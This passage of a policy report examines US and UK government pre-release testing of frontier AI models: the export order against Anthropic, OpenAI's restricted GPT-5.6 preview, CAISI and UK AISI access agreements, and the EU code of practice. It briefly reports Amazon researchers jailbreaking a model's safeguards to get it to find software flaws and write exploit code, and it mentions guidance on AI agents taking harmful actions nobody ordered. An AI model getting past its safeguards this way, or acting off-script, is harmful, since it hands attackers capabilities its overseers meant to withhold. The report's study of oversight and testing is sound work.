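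The draft that Trump turned down was not mandatory. The belief that it was may go back to early May, when news reports said the administration was considering a mandatory review, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* mentioned. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the later text and found only two notable differences: the later text cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters had to consult.

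The programme met much resistance even though it was voluntary. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) named two men who lobbied against the draft: David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could help China catch up, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed order did not ease that last concern.

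### The Pentagon's blacklist

By then Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing a government request. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government uses for companies or products that could endanger sensitive data. Sources date the designation to either February or March 2026.

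Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the label stops military contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the armed forces. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that the government would phase out Anthropic's tools over six months.

Anthropic sued. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but on April 8 an appeals court let it stand until the litigation ends, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*. The Pentagon then left Anthropic out of a round of agreements with other AI companies. Trump sounded friendlier on April 21, when he told CNBC that Anthropic's people had come to the White House and added, "I think they're shaping up".

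This dispute was about contract terms, not pre-release testing. Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the designation also cost Anthropic business with the Pentagon's other suppliers. Other developers could see that this government was willing to respond to a refusal by using a different power.

### The export order of June 12

The second action against Anthropic did not follow a refusal. On June 9 the company released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company, quoted by Reuters, said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval for the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted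 to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

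Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They used the jailbreak to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

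Anthropic thought this was minor. When it repeated the exercise, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company.

Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that concerns emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before, and other specialists doubted that it applied. Customers use these models over the internet, and the export rules generally don't cover remote access.

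The department sometimes writes privately to companies to tell them they need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Just Security also noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown a link, and the Amazon report is enough to explain the timing.

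Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day after a 19-day absence. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so customers got a slightly worse product because of a flaw that Anthropic considered unimportant.

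The terms of the release matter more than the filter. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to important new models, lend staff and computing power for testing, and work toward a "shared, voluntary" standard for the industry. The company had been cooperating on tests for nearly two years, and it may well have offered much of this anyway. No statute requires any of it, but Anthropic is plainly not free to drop its promises to the Commerce Department, which has put in writing what may happen if the company breaks them.

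### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off. On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would start with a limited preview because the government had asked it to. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026), and the preview would go to 20 partners.

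OpenAI described the arrangement differently inside and outside the company. Its public post said that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to The Information, Altman told staff in a June 25 memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Government approval would in effect require a permit for each customer, whereas only telling officials who the customers were would leave the choice to OpenAI.

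OpenAI's account to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, falls somewhere between the two. The company said it shared names and the government gave feedback. The article also reported that customers had to get government clearance first, which is closer to the memo.

OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and offered a safety reason for going slowly, saying in its post that no benchmark could capture every way people might misuse the model. Still, the model had not reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical. Altman also wrote publicly that the preview was "bad news" and that it replaced a planned open launch. The safety reason may have made the request easier to accept, but OpenAI would evidently have launched openly without the request.

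The request also went beyond the June order. Officials had not yet written the framework, and the order describes only early access for the government and a joint choice of early partners. It does not mention holding back a model that is ready for the public. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### What it is worth to say yes

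A developer in OpenAI's position should comply if the cost of the delay, D, is less than q × L, where q is the risk that refusing leads to an adverse order like the one Anthropic received, and L is what the order would cost the developer. This resembles Segerson and Miceli's rule for pledges, with an official's order in place of a law. However, Lutnick's letter had its effect within an evening, while a law takes months or years to pass.

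The durations in this example are real, but the amounts of money are invented because the companies' losses are not public. OpenAI's clearance came 12 days after its preview, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Suppose each day off general sale costs a developer $10 million.

- The 12-day delay costs $120 million.
- An order lasting 19 days costs $190 million in lost sales. Suppose broken contracts, refunds and damage to a planned stock market listing cost another $410 million, for a total of $600 million.

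The developer should then comply if it thinks the chance of an order is above 20% ($120 million ÷ $600 million). If lost sales were the only cost of an order, the chance would have to be above 63%. Most of the pressure therefore comes from the extra damage from a sudden recall. That damage was a real concern in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

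OpenAI also had to decide without knowing how long an order would last. By June 24, Anthropic's models had been off for 12 days under a letter that applied "until further notice". In the same example, a developer that expected an order to last 60 days would estimate its cost at $1.01 billion, and should comply with the request if the chance of an order is above about 12%.

This simple version assumes that a company that complies is safe from an order. Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise, because it had reportedly cooperated on testing and obtained approval before the order came. Complying only reduces the risk. The table uses the same invented costs of $120 million for the delay and $600 million for the order, and an assumed 40% chance of an order after a refusal.

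| Chance of an order after complying | Reduction in risk | What the reduction is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 points | $240 million | Comply |
| 15% | 25 points | $150 million | Comply |
| 30% | 10 points | $60 million | Refuse |

An order that looks arbitrary makes every developer more afraid of receiving one, but it also makes cooperation look like weaker protection. So governments that want companies to volunteer have a practical reason not to compel those that cooperate.

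OpenAI may have had other motives. It wanted a say in the permanent framework, and it may have valued good relations with Washington for their own sake. So the calculation shows that fear of an order could be enough to explain what OpenAI did, but not that fear was the reason.

### What happened to Meta

Meta's case comes closest to showing what happens to a company that holds out. By June 2026 it was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models for review. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. On June 23 the New York Times, citing four people who knew of the request, reported that the administration was pressing Meta in confidential emails to do the same (summarised in Reuters, 2026).

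Meta replied that it shared the administration's goals and hoped to sign the agreement soon (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). A month earlier, its chief executive had been lobbying against even a voluntary order.

On July 9, 16 days after the Times story, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to the public as a preview and let developers build on it. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) mentions neither a request for a delay nor a list of approved customers. On August 4, Meta attended the White House meeting on the still unpublished testing framework, where the companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Meta signed the Accord in September.

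Meta came under pressure, released a model with no visible restriction, suffered no known penalty and joined in within weeks. It is unclear whether Meta had signed the testing agreement by the July release.

Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.1 is some evidence that a developer could launch without the treatment OpenAI received. But the model was weaker than GPT-5.6 or Fable 5, at least on one coding leaderboard, and officials may have worried less about it. Meta also never refused to sign. It said it hoped to sign soon, which gave the government little reason to punish it, so nobody yet knows how the government would have responded to an outright refusal.

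### Who chooses the partners

The next dispute was about who gets a model before its general release. Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI ran a similar programme for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak. In July CNBC reported that the government would now have to approve the companies' lists of participants.

The approvals would reportedly come through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check them and distribute patches, but gave it no role in deciding who may use a model. The order covers partners separately, in section 3, which has developers and officials choose them together. If CNBC was right, officials had turned that joint choice into a veto and moved it to a programme with a different purpose.

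CNBC's story relied on anonymous sources and mostly described what the programme would do. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* treated the change as already in force, which goes beyond that evidence. A White House official denied it, saying that the administration does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official added, in a statement that Quartz also published.

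The denial is wrong about at least one case in June. Anthropic legally needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to foreigners between June 12 and June 30, and it restored the model to some American organisations only after the government approved this on June 26. The denial may be accurate about the law in July, when no such requirement remained.

### Is this licensing under another name?

De facto licensing means that companies in practice wait for government approval although no law requires a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, makes the fullest version of this charge. It argues that the administration's actions together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The administration set a secret standard for models, forced Anthropic's off the market, had OpenAI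 limit its launch and later cleared it, and pressed the last developer to join. The article says the export order "serves as an implicit threat" to every later model.

The think tank accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials have this power without published rules, a right of appeal or clear authority from Congress. For example, it says, officials could use a secret list of trusted partners to give the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, access to a new model before an election. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

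Several people on the right have made similar complaints. Neil Chilson, who was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission in Trump's first term, wrote with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute that the action against Anthropic "significantly escalates the centralisation of control" over advanced computing. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". The National also quoted him as saying that federal policy had gone within weeks from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque".

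Sacks thinks the restrictions themselves help China. He wrote that Trump's strategy for winning the AI race had been to favour innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Clear rules and a right of appeal would address much of Ball's concern, but they wouldn't satisfy Sacks. Not everyone on the right agrees with him. Before the order came out, Trump's ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged the president to sign it and called for more oversight.

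Anthropic, which has the most reason to complain, also wants a law. On the night of the export order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. At the end of June, it asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

The critics' charge holds only if developers wait for approval, officials can withhold it, and this applies across the industry. There is good evidence that developers wait, since OpenAI had a finished model and planned an open launch but held back until the administration cleared it. There is less evidence that officials can withhold approval. Altman's memo described approvals, but the public accounts name no customer whom officials turned down. The evidence that this applies across the industry is weakest, since it comes from two companies over about four weeks, and Meta released a model soon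 afterwards with no visible restriction.

Some of the critics' points also need correcting. The Center for American Progress calls the export order a stark contradiction of the June order's disclaimer. The export order did contradict the impression the disclaimer gave, but the disclaimer's text did not change the Commerce Department's powers. The think tank also says the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. That description fits the Pentagon's designation much better than the export order, which applied to a company that had reportedly submitted its model for testing. Nor was Anthropic's position in June "de facto", since Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence, however a court might have ruled on his authority to do so.

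In OpenAI's case, the law supports the White House's position that decisions rest "entirely with the companies". No statute or order required OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the company itself called the step voluntary. To show that the position also holds in practice, however, the White House would need an example of a developer that declined a request, released its model and lost nothing. Meta is the closest example, but it agreed to the request.

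On this evidence, de facto licensing is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6 between June 26 and July 8. OpenAI waited for approval that no law required, two weeks after the same government had shown what it could do to a competitor. It is still unclear whether a standing system exists for the whole industry. The unpublished August framework might settle that if it specifies what happens to a developer that declines.

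## Government safety testing that depends on company consent

CAISI, the office that tests frontier models for the US government, has none of the powers that its parent department used against Anthropic in June 2026. An unreleased model is on its developer's computers, so officials need the developer's permission to examine it. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law requiring developers to give that permission.

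### How a testing agreement works

In the United States, a developer and CAISI sign an agreement that sets the terms of testing. The first agreements, in 2024, were memorandums of understanding, which record the parties' intentions but usually can't be enforced in court. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the agreements without attaching the texts, so outsiders know the terms only in outline. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describe the steps below.

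1. The developer gives CAISI access to major new models before their public release and again afterwards. NIST mentioned no minimum number of days.
2. The developer frequently supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.
3. Evaluators from CAISI run the tests, and colleagues from other agencies may join them. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings.
4. CAISI shares what it learns with the developer and within the government, where a group of experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback.
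5. The developer decides what to change and when to release. NIST calls the changes "voluntary product improvements".

Developers remove safeguards for these tests because a finished product refuses dangerous requests. If testers asked it how to make a nerve agent, they would learn that it refuses but not whether it could answer correctly without its safeguards. That ability matters because users sometimes get around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But testing a model without safeguards reveals little about how well the public version's safeguards work.

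Suppose Harbour, the fictional developer introduced at the start of this report, plans to launch a model on March 20 and gives the testers a copy on March 6. On March 16 they find that it gives expert help with making a toxin. They can tell Harbour and other officials. Harbour can postpone the launch, add a filter, or launch the model unchanged. If it adds a filter, the testers can check it only if Harbour sends them the new version, and they have at most four days to do so before the launch.

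Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, UK AISI, can block a release. Another part of the American government might block one, as the Commerce Department showed when it used export law against Anthropic. A developer that ignored a serious warning from CAISI would therefore be taking a risk, though not because of the testing agreement.

NIST's announcements also don't specify what CAISI may publish. NIST's page for the centre includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI didn't need consent to test it because Z.ai had released the model's weights for anyone to download. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

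The centre still publishes some guidance. On October 16 it joined the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take harmful actions that nobody told them to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices are advice to developers and don't include what the government found in any company's model.

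### The American agreements since 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California's legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill, possibly within the week. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, this was a good time for the companies to show that testing could happen without a law. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, instead cited the wide expertise of the government's testers. Both reasons may have mattered. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that few company employees are cleared to see.

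The agreements outlasted the policy behind them. NIST had presented the tests as building on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked five months later. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. CAISI remained responsible for making voluntary agreements and testing for national security risks.

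By May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, CAISI had also renegotiated the two older ones to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the changes gave testers more or less access.

NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total does not show whether testing covered nearly all models or left large gaps. It appears to include tests done after release, and NIST did not say how many models the same companies had launched without any test.

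CAISI has no statute of its own. The Commerce Department created the original institute after Biden's order, and has since changed its name twice and rewritten its mission without a vote in Congress. A future commerce secretary could also close it without a vote.

The centre is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

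Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more of both.

More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

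### What companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Britain's arrangement began in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in a speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

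That November, Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In his speech (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023), he said that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models.

The document from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. Ten governments, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that somebody should assess models for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment. But the document doesn't commit any company to hand over a model, and it includes no deadline or list of models. If the companies promised more in private, the document doesn't record it.

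In a statement on the May 2024 Seoul summit, a minister told Parliament that the leaders at Bletchley had agreed to "the principle that states have a role" in testing (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*). This description is accurate, but a company can accept the principle and still decline to share its next model.

The Bletchley document also addressed which government should do the testing. Governments were to see that outside evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries", which for nearly all the leading models meant the United States. Britain and other countries where people would use the models remained responsible for protecting their citizens. Governments planned to share test results where they could do so safely, so the document gave Britain a stronger claim to American test results than to access to American models.

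### What the British testers received

By April 2024, Politico was reporting that the promised access had not materialised. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, wrote in *Safety first?* (2024) that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models.

That month Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether the institute had received the models and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan replied that the choice of models was "highly commercially sensitive information". She said the government expected "relevant action" where testers found risks, but did not say what would happen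 if a company took none.

The committee then said it was "concerned" about the reports of missing access, which, if true, would undermine the institute's mission. Computer Weekly reported that the committee asked the government to name the models tested before release, summarise the findings and say whether developers had changed anything as a result. The new Labour government replied in January 2025, 14 months after the summit. It said many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Another firm, Wiggin, noted that work to secure access agreements with developers was still under way.

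The institute's access to models did improve. Kanishka Narayan, a minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its founding. Google DeepMind gave the institute access to Gemini 3 before release. But when an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

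This secrecy has a reasonable justification, because a company might share less if ministers announced each unreleased model. However, it also hides refusals. If the government won't say that a developer has withheld a model, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer, and a tester without legal powers loses one of its few means of pressure.

### The White House asks for models first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for a restricted group of American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that UK AISI did not get the model, the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

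On September 24 Politico reported a likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The office was one of the two in the White House that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed senior American official explained that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The testing of GPT-6 Astra in Britain could still fit that policy, since American officials may have tested it first.

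A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly played down the effect, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. But when Mythos 5.1 came out, some officials had privately told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

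OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic also declined, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story. In its launch post, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic also had a broader reason to keep the model in the United States, because in June the Commerce Department had threatened new export controls to make it promise to work out protocols for Mythos and future models.

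The companies had clear reason to put the American government's wishes ahead of Britain's. UK AISI could not penalise a developer for withholding a model, and Britain had no testing law to enforce, whereas the White House had shown in June how much an American order could harm a company. A testing programme that depends on a company's consent therefore also depends on what other governments can do to that company. Britain could have lost access to Anthropic's model however good its relationship with the company was.

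On October 11, a few weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it after lobbying by Narayan, by then the AI minister. American developers could now give Britain early access "without running afoul" of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

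Narayan confirmed the change the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, when a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country using other people's technology has to be realistic about whether any deal will last. But he was very confident that Britain could test the latest generation of models.

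Britain quickly recovered its access by persuading the White House, but none of the published accounts mentions a written guarantee.

### How much policy rests on these tests

The best evidence that the government relied on the testing agreement comes from a parliamentary hearing on December 13, 2023, six weeks after Bletchley. Clark asked Donelan whether the government would introduce an AI bill in that session of Parliament. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), she said no and immediately described what the government was doing, including the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". She cited the agreement again when Clark pressed her.

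Her argument was partly about time, since new models were due within six months and a British law takes about a year to pass. She also feared that a hasty law would stifle innovation and said that the government needed to understand the risks first. Testing was one of several reasons for waiting, but she presented it to Parliament as protection that was already in place. Less than five months later, reports emerged that most of the big developers were not providing the models.

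In a March 2023 policy paper, the government said it expected to legislate to require existing regulators to have due regard to its AI principles, but it had put off even this modest measure. Clark asked what harm a one-clause bill on this could do. Donelan replied that it would be peculiar to legislate on only one aspect of AI.

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising a law on AI. A ministerial statement from early 2025 on the UK Parliament's website repeats the plan to place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The bill would build on the safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul. The government also promised to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, to strengthen its role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

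Of these two promises, only binding requirements on developers could stop companies from refusing the institute's tests. A statute for the institute would protect it from closure and perhaps from budget cuts, but testing would still depend on company consent. Proposals to give CAISI a firmer legal basis would also leave companies free to refuse.

Ministers repeatedly cited the institute while the bill failed to appear. On June 30, 2025, an MP asked for mandatory pre-release testing. The minister Feryal Clark answered on July 8 that legislation would come and that UK AISI's work was important for the same reason, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two weeks later, in a House of Lords debate on AI legislation, Lord Vallance said the government had formed the institute because safety was important (Parallel Parliament). Asked that October how mandatory tests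 would affect public risk, Narayan began by citing the institute's voluntary work with developers (Parallel Parliament).

By April 2026 the emphasis had shifted. When asked about independent assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan began by saying that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, meaning by the bodies that already oversee fields such as medicine and finance. In September 2026, more than two years after the government announced its plan for binding requirements, UK AISI was still testing models on a voluntary basis.

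The institute's budget is further evidence that Britain relies on companies' consent. UK AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, at roughly $80 million a year if the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI is right, but the staff and computing power this money pays for are of limited use without access to the models. Britain's foreign policy also depends on that access. The week Politico published its story, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed at the United Nations that the institute play a leading part in AI regulation and safety worldwide.

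American policy is less consistent. The government presents testing agreements as important for national security, yet it spends only $10 million a year on the centre that carries them out. The small budget might mean that officials rely less on the tests than their announcements suggest, or that they rely on other agencies' classified work or on the companies themselves. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when the administration also encourages companies to hire their own evaluators.

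### Consent against compulsion

Defenders of consent can point out that government testers in Britain and the United States have already examined unreleased models. American developers have often handed over versions without safeguards, which would be dangerous if they leaked. No statute in either country yet requires developers to provide this access. Donelan's point about speed has also held up reasonably well. She told the committee that Britain's testers were ready to evaluate models in 2023, while officials in Brussels expected the EU AI Office to need two to three years to become fully functional.

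Candour is harder to measure. Testers learn more when a developer's engineers explain where they think the model is weak, and people tend to volunteer less when lawyers check each answer against a legal duty. A company might respond to a testing law by supplying only what the law lists. But banks and drug makers talk to their regulators constantly, partly because the regulators have power over them.

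The record also supports the case against relying on consent. Access was late in 2024, when developers had not provided models the institute had requested. It was also often partial. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers usually sent prompts to a model through an online connection and could not inspect its training data. In September 2026, the institute risked losing access altogether, for reasons unrelated to safety testing in Britain.

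Drawing on interviews with dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society, the Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. Small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. Harbour's late filter is a benign example, since the company meant to make the model safer, but the testers would still be vouching for a version they hadn't seen.

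The institute proposed a law giving officials two main powers, to block the release of anything too dangerous and to compel companies to provide models, training data and documents. It compared the existing system to testing a new drug by standards that the manufacturer alone had set. It added that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, so the industry might have to pay fees.

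Testing can be meaningful even if a regulator can't refuse approval, and the institute went too far in arguing otherwise. A warning can lead a developer to fix a flaw, and officials who know what a model can do can prepare for it. For example, Narayan's staff could use this knowledge to protect government computer systems, whether or not a company delayed its launch. But the public can't easily check how often warnings have led to fixes, because the British government has declined to say.

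A British law would also have had limited force over Mythos 5.1. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access for testers a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. This would put pressure on a developer that wanted to sell a model there. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could have withheld the model from UK AISI without losing any planned British sales of it.

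For models on general sale, Parliament could require developers to let UK AISI test a model before release and still leave the release decision to the company. This would prevent most cases in which testers get access late or not at all, without making UK AISI a licensing body. It would not settle what a company should do when the UK government demands access to a model that the US government has asked it to withhold.

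## Voluntary promises that the law later enforces

A developer that lets UK AISI test one model can refuse to hand over the next, but it can less easily take back what it has told regulators or the public about its safety work, because several laws attach consequences to such statements even when they were voluntary. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet mandatory duties. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and three states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

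### The European code and the duties behind it

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is headquartered (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Four of the Act's articles determine what the voluntary code can do.

- Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.
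- Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering.
- Article 56 has the Commission's AI Office encourage the writing of codes of practice that cover these duties.
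- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), thirteen independent experts drew up the code. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

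Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't use the code must show by other adequate means that it complies. The legal obligations are the same either way, but using the code makes it easier to show that they have been met.

The duties therefore apply whether or not a company signs the code. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms, but it must still document its models. Signing alone also proves little, since a company has to follow the code before it can cite it as evidence of compliance.

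### What a company loses by not signing

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on August 1, 2025. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since shrunk to 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The company called parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

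Meta declined to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

The Commission told companies in advance that if they stayed out of the code, they would have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfied the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code's measures. They might also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they worked.

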